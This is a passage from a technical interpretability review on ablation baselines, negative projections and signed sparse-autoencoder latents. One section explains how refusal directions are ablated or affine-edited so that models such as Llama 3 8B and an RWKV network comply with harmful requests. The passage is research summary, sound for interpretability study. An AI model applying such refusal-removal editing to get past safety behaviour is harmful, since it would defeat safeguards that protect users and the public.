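| Zero | Nothing lies along the direction | 0 | 1 |
| Mean | The feature is at its average level | 0.5 | 0 |
| Resample | The feature's level is unrelated to this input | 0 or 1 | 1 or 0 (0.5 on average) |
| Optimal | The feature's level is the least damaging constant | 0.25 | 0.5 |

The optimal value follows from a short calculation, if we take the squared change in the unit's output as the measure of damage. The unit originally outputs 1 for unknown names and 0 for known ones. A constant $t$ makes it output the same number $c$ for all of them, with average damage

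$$\tfrac{1}{2}(1 - c)^2 + \tfrac{1}{2}c^2.$$

This is smallest at $c = 0.5$, which requires $t = 0.25$. The mean projection, $t = 0.5$, does worse because the unit's output is already zero there, so it does not produce the average output.

A fifth method, counterfactual ablation, takes the value from an input chosen to match the original except in the property under study. *AtP* (Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024) defines a component's contribution this way, which rules out zero and mean ablation because they insert values that never occur. The result still depends on which input the experimenter chooses. For example, swapping in an unknown name raises the "decline" output to 1, and swapping in a well-known one lowers it to 0.

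### One feature, two opposite effects

Zero ablation raises the "decline" signal from 0.4 to 1, so the feature seems to have been suppressing refusal. Mean ablation lowers the signal from 0.4 to 0, so the feature's low level seems to have been promoting refusal. Both experiments are valid because they evaluate the same function, $\max(0,\ 1 - 2t)$, at different points. Further measurements of the network would not establish either result as the feature's true effect.

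The claim that the unit fired because "known name" was absent is false if absence means a value of zero, since the feature was present at 0.3. Something close to it is true relative to the mean, because the feature was 0.2 below its mean and raising it to the mean would have stopped the unit from firing. Stating both levels removes the ambiguity, as in "the unit's output was 0.4 rather than 0 because $t$ was 0.3 rather than 0.5."

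Mean ablation has an advantage over zero ablation for studying absence because it can test a feature that is already at zero. It switches the feature on, here by moving $t$ from 0 to 0.5.

The advantage depends on the dataset, though. A latent that activates at strength 1 on one in a thousand tokens of ordinary text has a mean of 0.001, so mean ablation and zero ablation are almost the same for it. But the mean of a "known name" latent could be large over a set of questions about celebrities. *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* (2026) lists the reference distribution, replacement value and output metric among the choices that interpretability studies often leave implicit.

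### Refusal as an affine function

A linear function of the activation vector has no constant term, so it is zero at the origin. An affine function adds a constant, which moves its zero point elsewhere. Marshall, Scherlis and Belrose (*Refusal in LLMs is an Affine Function*, 2024) objected that most work on feature directions assumed the linear case without justification. Typical activations are often far from the origin, and the typical level of a behaviour is usually not zero.

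They tested the point on refusal. Earlier researchers had taken the average activation vector on harmful prompts, $r^+$, and on harmless prompts, $r^-$, and used the difference, $r = r^+ - r^-$, as the refusal direction. One existing method simply steered with $r$. Another, directional ablation, removed the vector's component along $r$, which sets the projection to zero. The new method, affine concept editing, also removes the component but then restores the average harmless level:

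$$v' = v - \text{proj}_r(v) + \text{proj}_r(r^-) + \alpha r.$$

Here $\text{proj}_r(v)$ is the part of $v$ that lies along $r$. Setting $\alpha = 0$ puts all prompts at the average level for harmless prompts, and $\alpha = 1$ puts them at the average for harmful ones. Suppose the harmless average is 4 and the harmful average is 6. Directional ablation would move the projection to 0, which is 4 below the harmless average and twice the distance between the two averages.

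Marshall and colleagues applied affine editing at a single middle layer of ten open-weight models and had Llama 3 70B judge whether each response was a refusal. In examples from Llama 3 8B, the steered model refused both a harmless and a harmful request at $\alpha = 1$ and answered both at $\alpha = 0$. Adding $r$ alone gave less control because the outcome still depended on how much refusal the prompt had already produced. Affine editing differed most clearly from directional ablation in Hermes Eagle RWKV v5, a recurrent network. Directional ablation made the model output nonsense, while affine editing with $\alpha = 0$ produced fluent text that complied with the request.

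Of this evidence, the RWKV result bears most directly on the reference level. The comparison with adding $r$ mainly shows the benefit of overwriting the old projection, which directional ablation does too. The method also worked best on Llama 3 8B at $\alpha = -0.5$ and $\alpha = 1.5$, slightly beyond the two averages, so even the average over prompts that the model answers was not quite the point where refusal disappeared.

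Later work adopted the affine view. *COSMIC* (2025), which searches for refusal directions automatically, uses both affine and zero-based editing. *MidSteer* (2026) treats steering in general as an affine transformation and extends it from erasing one concept to replacing it with another.

### Optimal ablation

Li and Janson, in *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (2024), asked how well a model could do without a given component. They required the replacement value to carry no information about the current input, a requirement that zero, mean and resample ablation all satisfy. Such a replacement deletes information that later layers needed, and it may insert false information, which they call spoofing. For example, replacing an activation with one from a different input can make the model treat the current input as that other input. To measure deletion alone, they looked for the replacement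 that harms the model's performance least.

The best constant does at most as much damage as any random replacement that is independent of the input, because the random replacement's expected damage is an average over the constants it might take. Optimal ablation therefore does at most as much damage as any of the other three methods, and any extra damage they do must come from spoofing. If everything downstream is linear and damage is squared error, the best constant is the mean, which is a reason to use mean ablation in that case. In other cases, Li and Janson find the constant by gradient descent, usually starting from the mean.

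Their main test used GPT-2 small on sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave the apple to", which the model should complete with "John". For the median component, optimal ablation did 11 per cent as much damage as zero ablation, 18 per cent as much as resample ablation and 33 per cent as much as mean ablation. By this account, most of what the older methods measured was spoofing. Optimal ablation's ranking of components was also the closest to that of counterfactual ablation, with a rank correlation of 0.91, compared with 0.83 for mean and resample ablation and 0.59 for zero ablation.

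For a claim about an absent feature, however, the least damaging constant may be the wrong reference. In the running example, that constant is 0.25, a compromise between the values for known and unknown names. Setting $t$ to 0 instead gives the "decline" unit the input it would get for an unknown name. This counts as spoofing if the aim is to delete information, but a researcher needs that input to study the effects of the feature's absence. The absence of a feature differs from the absence of information about it, so the two call for different reference levels.

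Li and Janson also note that some components may have no neutral value, and that an optimised constant may bring out mechanisms that the model did not use before. The method has nonetheless become a standard option, and *MIB* (2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, includes it.

### How often the choice matters

In many models, zero and mean ablation give nearly the same results. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* compared them in five models from the Gemma, Llama and Qwen families by ablating the components that mattered for one task and measuring how much accuracy fell on that task and others. For whole attention heads, which move information between tokens, and whole blocks of neurons, the accuracy losses under the two methods had a correlation of 0.97. For individual neurons, the correlation was 0.80 or 0.86, depending on how the researchers selected them.

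*Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* (2025) suggests that zero ablation and mean ablation agree when a model's mean activations are close to zero, because both methods then insert almost the same number. In five models, mean activations were on the order of 0.0001 or smaller, and the correlation between the two methods was at least 0.988. The correlation was 0.77 in Gemma and only 0.54 in GPT-2, whose mean activations are often significantly different from zero. Researchers can check the mean activations before running any ablations.

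The choice of replacement value can affect what a study finds. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) searched GPT-2 small for backup heads, which take over when other heads stop working. Ablating one head at a time identified them with a score of 0.60 under zero ablation and 0.75 under mean ablation, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. A ranking designed to account for this compensation scored at least 0.94 with every replacement value tested, so changing the ranking method helped more than changing the replacement value.

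The results in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* are harder to judge. Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) extracted the connections that five small Pythia models use to copy a sequence, separately for common and rare tokens, and tested whether the connections found for one group of tokens helped that group more than the others. Under resample ablation, they did, and the advantage was small but statistically significant, at 0.016 to 0.029 in accuracy. Under zero ablation, the advantage was at most 0.012 and changed sign in two models. Under mean ablation, it was not significant in any model.

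Bayat Makou and colleagues conclude that the advantage was a product of resampling. Their zero-ablation result only weakly supports this, because the larger models had fallen to near chance. The mean-ablation result is also unclear. The advantage was not significant, but its estimate in the three largest models was between 0.05 and 0.07, which is larger than under resampling but noisier. In most comparisons, the connections still helped the other tokens nearly as much, which supports the broader conclusion that the models do not have a separate mechanism for each group.

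No baseline is best for every purpose. Zero ablation needs no dataset and removes a component's entire contribution, while mean ablation removes only the part that varies between inputs. *Thinking Sparks!* (2025) used zero ablation to test attention heads for this reason, after finding that mean ablation often barely distinguished one group of heads from another. Mean ablation is suited to measuring what a component contributes on a particular input, and *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) evaluates circuits with it. Resampling is a stricter test of whether a component is irrelevant, because the output has to be preserved under any value the component normally takes. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) reports that this was much harder to satisfy than mean ablation, and uses the mean instead.

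### Activations the network never produces

One objection to all of these methods is that they put the network into states it never normally reaches, so its response may reveal little about how it normally works. Zero may be far from any natural activation. The mean of two clusters lies between them, as 0.5 does in our example. Resampling gives one component a natural value, but that value may never occur together with the values of the other components.

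Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, built a small network to show how this can mislead. It sorts inputs into classes A and B. Adding the average difference between the classes to a B input changes the output to A, as a researcher would expect if that difference were the feature. But for one of the two kinds of B input, the output changes only because the intervention activates a hidden unit that is off for every natural input of either class. Divergences from natural activations can also be harmless, for instance when they lie in directions that don't affect later layers.

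Li and Janson think the general objection is too strict. The other neurons in a layer usually almost determine a neuron's value, so changing that value alone nearly always creates a new combination. Li and Janson care about whether the new value gives later computation misleading information, which can happen even when the value is natural. That criterion is better but hard to apply. Grant and colleagues had no general method for telling harmful divergences from harmless ones, and *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026), a follow-up on that problem, points out that in a real network nobody knows in advance which interventions succeed for the right reason.

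In the running example, no name has $t = 0.5$, but the "decline" unit gives the same output there as it does for well-known names, so the unnatural value does no harm. If the network had a unit that fired only when $t$ was between 0.4 and 0.6, mean ablation would switch it on for every name in the dataset, and any effect of that unit would look like an effect of the missing feature.

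## Opposite or absent: what a negative projection can mean

The word "hot" has two kinds of opposite. "Not hot" is its contradictory, because exactly one of the two is true of any cup of tea. "Cold" is its contrary, because tea can't be both hot and cold but can be neither, if it's lukewarm. Aristotle drew this distinction, and later logicians built it into a diagram called the square of opposition. There, the contrary of "every name is familiar" is "no name is familiar", while its contradictory is the weaker "some name is not familiar".

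A latent that replaces negative values with zero can indicate that a feature is absent, but not that its opposite is present. For a "hot" latent, zero covers both "cold" and "lukewarm". A projection can also indicate the opposite, because it can be negative. In the running example, the "known name" projection $t$ is −0.8 on one input. This might mean only that the name is not known, or something more specific, such as that the network represents the name as unfamiliar.

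### Four readings of −0.8

| Reading | Source of the value | Evidence that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Plain absence | The input lacks the feature, and the neutral level of $t$ happens to be below zero | Text without any names has about the same projection |
| Opposite feature | The network marks the name as unfamiliar | Unfamiliar names have much lower projections than text without names |
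| Interference | Directions of other features overlap with this one | Subtracting the other features' contributions brings $t$ close to zero |
| Unrelated feature on the same axis | The network stores some other property along the opposite direction | The inputs with the lowest projections share a property that has nothing to do with names |

The size of the value helps to judge whether interference caused it. A single unrelated feature of strength 4 would produce −0.8 if its direction overlapped with "known name" by −0.2. If overlaps are closer to 0.02 in size, as they can be in a space of 2,048 dimensions, producing −0.8 would take forty unrelated features of strength 1, all with negative overlaps, which is unlikely when few features are present.

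It is harder to tell an opposite feature from an unrelated one, because both give a group of inputs strongly negative values. The difference is that unrelated features can occur together. No name is both familiar and unfamiliar, but if the negative end of the direction stands for French text, a famous name in a French sentence has both properties. The two contributions then cancel, as in the toy network of Shi and colleagues. The famous name could end up at $t = 0$, and the network would decline to answer a question about a familiar person.

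To find out what the negative end stands for, a researcher can look for the inputs that lower the value most. Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and colleagues (2026) proposed this for image models in *What is Missing?*. They search for the input that minimises a neuron's value before its activation function, because after a ReLU, an input that inhibits the neuron and one that merely fails to activate it both give zero.

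One test of the method used a small hand-built network, modelled on a motion detector in fruit flies, whose output is rightward motion minus leftward motion. The inputs that activated it most showed rightward motion but did not reveal the subtraction. Minimising the output revealed the leftward motion that suppresses it. Equal amounts of both motions cancel, so the detector gives the same output for them as for a still scene.

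### Directions as contrasts

Much of the research on linear representations starts from pairs of opposites, so neither end of a direction stands for absence. Park, Choe and Veitch (2023), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, used pairs of words that differ in only one concept, such as "man" and "woman" or "king" and "queen". A language model has a vector for each word it can output, and it scores the word by taking the dot product of that vector with the final activation vector. By their definition, male⇒female has a linear representation in these word vectors if the difference between the two vectors points the same way in every pair. The researcher chooses the order within the pairs, and reversing it to female⇒male reverses the direction and the sign of every projection onto it.

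Park and colleagues proved that this direction sets the odds between the two words of a pair. If the next word is going to be either "king" or "queen", then

$$\log \frac{P(\text{queen})}{P(\text{king})} = \alpha\, p,$$

where $p$ is the product of the final activation vector with the male⇒female direction and $\alpha$ is a positive constant that depends on the pair. With $\alpha = 1$, a value of −0.8 gives "queen" a probability of 31 per cent and "king" 69 per cent. A value of 0 gives even odds. The negative value therefore carries as much information as a positive one of the same size, and zero means that the model has no preference between the two words.

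Many features have no natural partner of this kind. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) gives the example of a Golden Gate Bridge feature, to which the method of pairs does not naturally extend. "Is an animal" has the same problem, since a non-animal can be many different things.

Park, Choe and colleagues (2024), in *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models*, extended the theory to such cases. They distinguish a binary contrast, such as mammal⇒bird, from a binary feature, such as animal or not animal. They prove that if the "animal" feature has a perfect linear representation, then with a suitable origin for the word vectors, every animal word has the same positive projection on the "animal" direction and every other word has a projection of zero. "Cat" and "dog" must have equal projections because otherwise moving along the direction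 would also change the odds between them.

They expect real models to show some scatter around both values, so a word with a slightly negative projection here simply lacks the feature. To test the theory on Gemma 2B, they took 593 noun categories from WordNet, a database that arranges English words by meaning. They estimated each category's direction from some of its words and projected the held-out words onto it. On a scale where the theory predicts 1 for members and 0 for other words, the held-out words were near 1 and random words near 0. The pattern disappeared when they shuffled the word vectors.

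In this theory, features also combine into contrasts. The direction for mammal⇒bird is the "bird" vector minus the "mammal" vector, so bird words have a positive product with it, mammal words have a negative one, and words such as "table" have a product of zero. The two features are therefore contraries on this direction, and zero means that both are absent.

The theorem covers word vectors, though, and an activation vector can have a negative projection even on a direction like "animal". Suppose the animal words have a projection of 1 and the final activation vector has a projection of −0.8, in the theorem's coordinates. That component multiplies the odds of each animal word against each other word by $e^{-0.8}$, or about 0.45, whereas a projection of zero would leave them unchanged. The negative value therefore makes animal words less likely relative to other words, without favouring any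 particular alternative. Park and colleagues limit their analysis to the final layer, where the effect on the output is easy to calculate. In earlier layers, the effect depends on what the later layers compute from the projection.

### Flipping a sign

Researchers who train a dictionary don't have pairs of words to tell them which end of an axis to call positive. Suppose the dictionary allows negative coefficients and describes an activation vector as a sum of terms $a\,d$, where $d$ is a direction and $a$ its coefficient. Because

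$$a\,d = (-a)(-d),$$

we can reverse the direction and the coefficient together on every input without changing the sum. The reconstruction error is the same, and so is any penalty that depends only on the sizes of the coefficients or on how many are nonzero. A projection of −0.8 on "known name" becomes +0.8 on "unknown name". Which of the two is "present" is a label.

The sign of each entry can be flipped independently, so a dictionary with $p$ entries has $2^p$ equally good versions for any order of the entries, as *Sparse Modeling for Image and Vision Processing* (2014) notes. *Dictionary Identification* (2009) traces this ambiguity to independent component analysis, an earlier method for separating mixed signals, and studies when a dictionary can be recovered only up to the order and signs of its entries. AbsTopK, the design by Zhu and colleagues that keeps negative values, has the same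 ambiguity.

The sparsity penalty rules out most other changes of description. Yao, Li and Liu (2026) point out in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* that, without the penalty, a matching change to the directions would cancel any invertible mixing of the coefficients. A penalty on each coefficient separately leaves only reorderings and sign flips. For example, rotating the coefficients (1, 0) by 45 degrees gives about (0.71, 0.71), which has two nonzero entries instead of one. Flipping the first sign gives (−1, 0), which has the same penalty as (1, 0).

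Flipping the signs of a direction and its coefficient also leaves a zero coefficient at zero. So in a dictionary with signed coefficients, whether a latent is off doesn't depend on which sign its direction was given, but inferring from a positive coefficient that its feature is present does.

Requiring every coefficient to be zero or more removes the freedom, because flipping a positive coefficient would make it negative. The price is that $d$ and $-d$ become separate entries, so an axis that matters at both ends needs two latents. In the running example, the pair would be

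$$k = \max(0, t), \qquad q = \max(0, -t), \qquad t = k - q.$$

At $t = -0.8$, the "known" latent $k$ is 0 and the "unknown" latent $q$ is 0.8. Setting $k = 0.5$ and $q = 1.3$ would give the same difference, but the sparsity penalty rules this out because one active latent is enough. At most one latent of such an antipodal pair is on, and both can be off, as with contraries. A dictionary may also lack an entry for one of the two ends. Zhu and colleagues object that the usual designs either split an axis in two or lose one side of it.

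Requiring non-negative coefficients fixes a feature's sign only once the decoder's constant is fixed. Suppose a feature always has the value 0 or 1 along $d$. A dictionary can use a latent $f$ along $d$, or it can add $d$ to the constant and use a latent $1 - f$ along $-d$. Both latents are non-negative and give perfect reconstructions. The sparsity penalty favours the latent that is active less often, so the dictionary represents the rarer state as the presence of something. If the feature is 1 on a tenth of the inputs, the dictionary will have a latent for the feature. If it is 1 on nine tenths, the dictionary will have a latent for the feature's absence.

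### The test by readers

A better way to decide whether −0.8 should count as something present is to hold everything else fixed, move $t$ from −0.8 to 0 and see whether any reader's output changes. The linear reader's output falls from 2.6 to 1, so −0.8 counts as something present for it, while the rectified reader's output stays at 1. If every reader were rectified, the network would behave the same at −0.8 and at 0, and "absent" would describe both states correctly, even if the most negative inputs all shared some property.

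A single network can contain both kinds of reader, so the same negative value may count as present for one part of the network and absent for another. It could also contain a reader that computes $\max(0, -t)$, which outputs 0.8 when $t = -0.8$ and 0 when $t$ is zero or positive. Such a reader would be the clearest sign of an opposite feature, because it responds only to negative values.

Moving $t$ to zero gives different information from raising it to a positive value. Hesse and colleagues use the second kind of intervention to define an encoded absence. In their definition, a neuron encodes the absence of a concept if adding the concept to the input lowers the neuron's activation. Both of our readers therefore encode the absence of "known name" at −0.8, since raising $t$ to 0.5 brings the activation of either one to zero. The definition identifies an inhibitory connection, but we can't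 use it to tell whether the starting point was an absence or an opposite.

Directional ablation has a similar limitation. Yao and colleagues point out that ablation depends only on the line along which the refusal vector lies, whereas steering also depends on the vector's length. Steering with $d$ and with $-d$ has opposite effects, but ablating either one subtracts the same vector, $(x \cdot d)\,d$, from the activation vector $x$. So ablation can show that an axis matters, but interpreting the result for a given input also requires the sign of that input's projection.

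The reader test does not show where a negative value came from. Interference of −0.8 would raise the linear reader's output to 2.6, just as an opposite feature would. A null result also applies only to the readers the researcher examined, but every later layer can read from the residual stream.

### Is "known" absent, or is "unknown" present?

In Claude 3.5 Haiku, known-name features inhibit a default refusal, so the model seems to refuse when those features are absent. Gemma 2 2B has a latent for unknown names, and its refusals seem to result from that latent being present.

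The "known" and "unknown" latents in Gemma behave more like contraries than contradictories, since both can be off at once. Ferrando and colleagues counted a name as known if the model got at least two facts about it right, and as unknown if it got all of them wrong. They discarded the names in between. They then searched for latents that were active on one group and not the other, leaving out any that were active on more than 2 per cent of random tokens. Both latents are therefore off on most ordinary text, so "known" being off does not imply that "unknown" is on.

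The effects on refusals suggest that the two latents are separate directions rather than an antipodal pair. If they were antipodal, adding the "known" direction would be the same as subtracting the "unknown" direction, and a large addition should lower refusals about as much as removing the "unknown" component entirely. But adding "known" lowered refusals only slightly, while the weight edit that removed the "unknown" direction lowered them sharply. The comparison is imperfect because the researchers added the vector only at the name's last token and the tokens that close the instruction, whereas the edit affected every token.

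The "unknown" latent also passes the reader test. Some of Gemma's attention heads retrieve facts about a name from its last token, and they attend to that token more for known names than for unknown ones. Adding the "unknown" direction reduced this attention even for known names, and adding the "known" direction increased it. These effects were weaker in the larger Gemma 2 9B. The dictionaries came from the model before Google tuned it for chat, which suggests that a marker for unfamiliar names already existed and that the tuning, which encouraged refusals, made use of it.

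In Claude 3.5 Haiku, the two explanations form a chain. Anthropic's researchers found features for unfamiliar names that promote the "can't answer" features. The name's tokens and a general "first names" feature activate the unfamiliar-name features, and known-name features inhibit them. An unfamiliar-name feature therefore roughly means "a name, but not a known one". Hesse and colleagues use the same construction, with a positive input from one concept and a negative weight on another, to prove that networks can encode absences.

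One of Claude's mistakes shows how the absence of one feature can activate another. Asked for a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, Claude named a famous one that he did not write. Some of the known-name features were weakly active. When the researchers strongly inhibited these features, the "unfamiliar name" and "can't answer" features became more active, and the model eventually declined to answer.

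Three versions of the running example show which experiments can distinguish between the explanations. Let $k$ be the "known" latent and $u = \max(0,\ 1 - 2k)$ be an "unfamiliar name" unit. An unknown name has $k = 0$, so $u = 1$.

| Circuit | "Decline" unit | Unknown name | Same name, $k$ raised to 0.5 | Same name, $u$ held at 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | $\max(0,\ 1 - 2k)$ | 1 | 0 | 1 |
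| Mixed | $\max(0,\ 0.5 - k + 0.5u)$ | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Relay | $u$ | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Without interventions, the three circuits give the same output for every name. Raising $k$ also has the same effect in all three, so the Batkin experiment, in which switching on the "known answer" features stopped the refusal, did not distinguish them. It showed that the absence of "known" was a cause of the refusal, which is true in all three circuits.

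Holding $u$ at zero does separate them. The weight edit in Gemma comes close to this experiment, because it removes the "unknown" component on names that the model doesn't know. Refusals then drop sharply, which is evidence against the direct circuit and fits both the mixed and relay circuits. So in Gemma, the absence of "known" does not seem to be enough to cause most refusals when "unknown" is also absent.

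In Claude, however, activating the "unfamiliar name" features on the Michael Jordan prompt did not make the model refuse. In the relay circuit, setting $u$ to 1 should always produce a refusal. In the mixed circuit, a very familiar name with $k = 1$ gives $0.5 - 1 + 0.5 = 0$, so the model would still answer. In the direct circuit, $u$ has no effect. The result therefore counts against the relay circuit but is consistent with the other two.

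These experiments are too coarse to measure how much of a refusal comes from each source. Ameisen and colleagues usually changed several features at once, tried different layers and used the one with the largest effect, then checked whether other features and the output moved in the expected direction. To separate the direct circuit from the mixed one in Claude, a researcher could hold the "unfamiliar name" features at zero on the Batkin prompt, leave the known-name features off, and measure how much the probability of refusal falls.

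## Dictionaries that allow negative values

A non-negative dictionary needs a second latent, pointing in the opposite direction, to distinguish a "known name" projection of −0.8 from one of 0. Some researchers have instead trained dictionaries whose latents can go negative. They argue that requiring non-negative values splits axes that the network treats as one, such as male and female, or positive and negative sentiment. If they are right, a zero in a signed dictionary should be better evidence that the activation has no component along that direction.

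### Keeping the largest values of either sign

Zhu and colleagues' AbsTopK keeps TopK's limit of $k$ active latents but allows them to be negative. In the simplified problem from which they derived TopK, setting a latent with pre-activation $u$ to zero adds $u^2/2$ to the reconstruction error, whatever the sign of $u$. With at most $k$ active latents, keeping the $k$ pre-activations with the largest absolute values, signs included, therefore minimizes the error.

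Suppose only two latents can be active at once, the "known name" latent has a pre-activation of 0.3, and the strongest other latents are at 0.9 and −0.4. TopK keeps the 0.9 and the 0.3, while AbsTopK keeps the 0.9 and the −0.4 and sets "known name" to zero.

An AbsTopK latent is off when at least $k$ others have pre-activations with larger absolute values. A negative pre-activation alone never turns it off, which removes one ambiguity of TopK's zeros. But on a token with many strong latents, it can be off with a pre-activation of −0.8 or 0.5, so its zeros do not correspond to any fixed range of projections.

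### A dead zone with two sides

Zhu and colleagues pointed out that a JumpReLU could also have a threshold on each side of zero, and left that design for later work. Wieciech, Awrahman and colleagues (2026), in *Sign-Aware Gated Sparse Autoencoders*, built one on the Gated design. Each latent computes the projection on its own direction $d$, measured from the decoder's constant, and turns it into a gate score:

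$$t = d \cdot (x - b_{\text{dec}}), \qquad \pi = \alpha t + \beta.$$

Training learns the offset $\beta$ and the scale $\alpha$, which is always positive. The latent's value is then

$$a = \begin{cases} \max(0,\ g^{+} t + m) & \text{if } \pi > \delta^{+} \\ -\max(0,\ -g^{-} t + m) & \text{if } \pi < -\delta^{-} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

The thresholds $\delta^{+}$ and $\delta^{-}$ mark the ends of a dead zone, the range of gate scores in which the latent is off. Outside it, the gains $g^{+}$ and $g^{-}$ and the constant $m$ set the size of the value. As in the original Gated design, the thresholds determine only whether a latent is active and do not shrink its value.

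In this design, whether a latent is "off" depends on the projection $t$ onto the latent's own direction, because there is no separate encoder row. The dead zone need not be centred on zero. Wieciech and colleagues show that two different thresholds are equivalent to one shared threshold $\theta$ with a different $\beta$, so a latent is off when $t$ lies within $\theta/\alpha$ of $-\beta/\alpha$. This centre is a reference level that training sets separately for each latent. A latent can also output zero outside the dead zone, when the formula for its size gives zero, but this happened in at most 0.1 per cent of the cases where the gate was open.

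The running example uses the simplest settings, with a decoder constant of zero, $\alpha$ and both gains equal to 1, $\beta$ and $m$ equal to 0, and both thresholds at 0.2. The table compares this latent with a JumpReLU latent with the same threshold. The last three columns give the linear reader's actual output and the output that each latent implies.

| Projection $t$ | JumpReLU latent | Two-sided latent | Reader, actual | Implied by JumpReLU | Implied by two-sided |
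|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| −0.1 | 0 | 0 | 1.2 | 1 | 1 |
| −0.8 | 0 | −0.8 | 2.6 | 1 | 2.6 |

The two-sided latent is correct in the last row without a second latent. Like any thresholded latent, it discards the value −0.1, which the reader uses. If the network contained only the rectified reader, the latent would be active for a difference that does not affect the network.

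Bolik and colleagues examined latents in Gemma that were zero after they added adjectives. Most had pre-activations between $-\theta$ and $\theta$, where a two-sided latent with the same threshold is also zero, so allowing negative values would have changed few of them.

Wieciech and colleagues counted the tokens whose gate score fell within 0.05 standard deviations of an edge of the dead zone and found 2 to 6 in 10,000 for the average latent. But with 64 of 16,384 latents active per token, the average latent is active on only about 39 tokens in 10,000, so there are between 6 and 16 near-edge tokens for every 100 activations. When a gate score leaves the dead zone, the latent's value jumps from zero to between a fifth and two thirds of its typical size.

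### What the better scores show

Zhu and colleagues compared AbsTopK with TopK and JumpReLU dictionaries on GPT-2 small, Pythia-70M, Gemma 2 2B and Qwen3-4B. AbsTopK reconstructed activation vectors more accurately at most sparsity levels, and replacing the real vectors with its reconstructions usually worsened the models' predictions less.

They also ran seven probing and steering tasks. Six of these come from the SAEBench benchmark and give each dictionary a score, which the paper reports for two layers of each model. AbsTopK had the highest score in 40 of the 48 comparisons, tied in one and lost the other seven. It did best on two tests of whether ablating a few latents removes one property and leaves others intact. In one, a classifier learns from biographies in which every professor is male and every nurse is female, and the ablation should stop it relying on gender. AbsTopK won both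 tests in all eight combinations of model and layer, usually by 0.02 to 0.07 on a scale where 1 is ideal. But Wieciech and colleagues avoided these two tests because an audit earlier in 2026 had questioned the tests' reliability.

Zhu and colleagues compared steering methods on HarmBench, a set of harmful requests, where they treat a higher score as safer. Steering at layer 18 of Qwen3-4B raised the score from 17.0 to 81.3 with AbsTopK, 79.1 with JumpReLU and 78.2 with TopK. The score on MMLU, a general knowledge exam, fell from 77.3 to 75.9, 75.0 and 75.2 respectively. Steering with the difference between average activations on labelled examples, which needs no dictionary, did about as well as AbsTopK.

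These gains do not show that networks contain two-ended axes, because a signed dictionary can produce every sum that a non-negative dictionary of the same width and budget can, and others besides. The best signed dictionary is therefore at least as accurate as the best non-negative one on any data, including data in which no feature has an opposite. Trained dictionaries can fall short of the best, however, so a signed one may be less accurate than a non-negative one. When Wieciech and colleagues trained several designs on the output of a neuron block in Pythia-1B, the signed AbsTopK explained 67 per cent of the variation, compared with 71 per cent for the non-negative Gated SAE and 74 per cent for their own design.

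Zhu and colleagues' direct evidence for two-ended features is one latent. They wrote pairs of sentences that differed only in the word "man" or "woman", and the latent was positive on "man" and negative on "woman". They hoped for this behaviour, but one chosen example cannot show how common it is.

### Does one signed latent replace two?

If a fraction $p$ of features come in opposite pairs, a signed dictionary needs $1 - p/2$ times as many latents as a non-negative one. Each latent has roughly 2,048 parameters that specify its direction, and a sign-aware latent has three more parameters than a Gated one. Wieciech and colleagues calculate that the signed dictionary has fewer parameters in total once $p$ exceeds about 0.3 per cent.

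The first test of the sign-aware SAE used artificial data with 128 axes in 512 dimensions, where each axis was active 5 per cent of the time and could take either sign. A non-negative Gated SAE with 128 latents captured part of the positive side of the axes and almost nothing of the negative side. With 256 latents it captured both. The sign-aware SAE captured both with 128 latents, and its reconstruction error was within 0.1 per cent of the larger dictionary's. So when the data consist of axes that can take either sign, one signed latent can replace two non-negative ones.

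On activation vectors from Pythia-1B and SmolLM3-3B, a sign-aware dictionary of 16,384 latents roughly matched a Gated one of 32,768. The share of variation explained differed by between −0.8 and +2.2 percentage points across six settings: the attention output, neuron-block output and residual stream at the middle of each model. However, most of the Gated dictionary's latents were often dead, meaning that they were never active. For Pythia's neuron block, 74 per cent were dead, which left about 8,600 working latents, compared with about 16,350 in the sign-aware dictionary. The comparison is therefore weak evidence about whether each sign-aware latent replaced a pair of Gated ones.

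Depending on the setting, between 4 and 77 per cent of the sign-aware latents took both positive and negative values often enough for the researchers to measure each side. This does not establish how the two sides are related.

### A blinded audit of the two sides

Wieciech and colleagues sampled 150 latents that used both signs, 25 from each setting. For each latent, they collected twelve passages that activated the positive side and twelve that activated the negative side. They removed the labels and activation values and gave both sets to two language models as judges. Each judge described the two sets, then classified the relation between them as coherent opposition, the same domain without opposition, unrelated, or unclear.

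The judges agreed on how the two sides were related for 135 latents, and found coherent opposition in two of them (1.5 per cent, confidence interval 0 to 4.7). They found none in random pairings of sides from different latents, but the difference is not statistically significant. They called the two sides unrelated in 64 per cent of cases, compared with 65 per cent for random pairings and 59 per cent for AbsTopK latents. Wieciech and colleagues had preregistered the hypothesis that their latents would score higher than the random pairings.

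The judges' limitations could also explain the null result. Agreement between them was moderate (a kappa of 0.50, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect). When both sets came from the same side of a single latent, the judges recognised a relation only 75 per cent of the time. They found both sides of a latent at least partly interpretable in only 36 per cent of cases, and they could not have identified an opposition between sides they could not interpret. However, both judges correctly labelled all four test items that contained a clear opposition. The true rate of opposition may well be higher than 1.5 per cent, but if opposition were the usual relation, the judges should have found it much more often between the two sides of a latent than in random pairings.

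One exception had concrete, countable nouns on one side and abstract plural nouns on the other. A more typical latent in Pythia, which the researchers picked out by hand, is positive in passages about groups campaigning for education reform and negative in passages about media companies owned by Rupert Murdoch.

Wieciech and colleagues give a plausible reason, which is that the training objective contains nothing about meaning. Consider two features that never occur together, with directions $u$ and $v$ whose overlap is $c$. If the dictionary has only one signed latent to spend on them, the best direction for it loses a fraction

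$$\frac{1 + c}{2}$$

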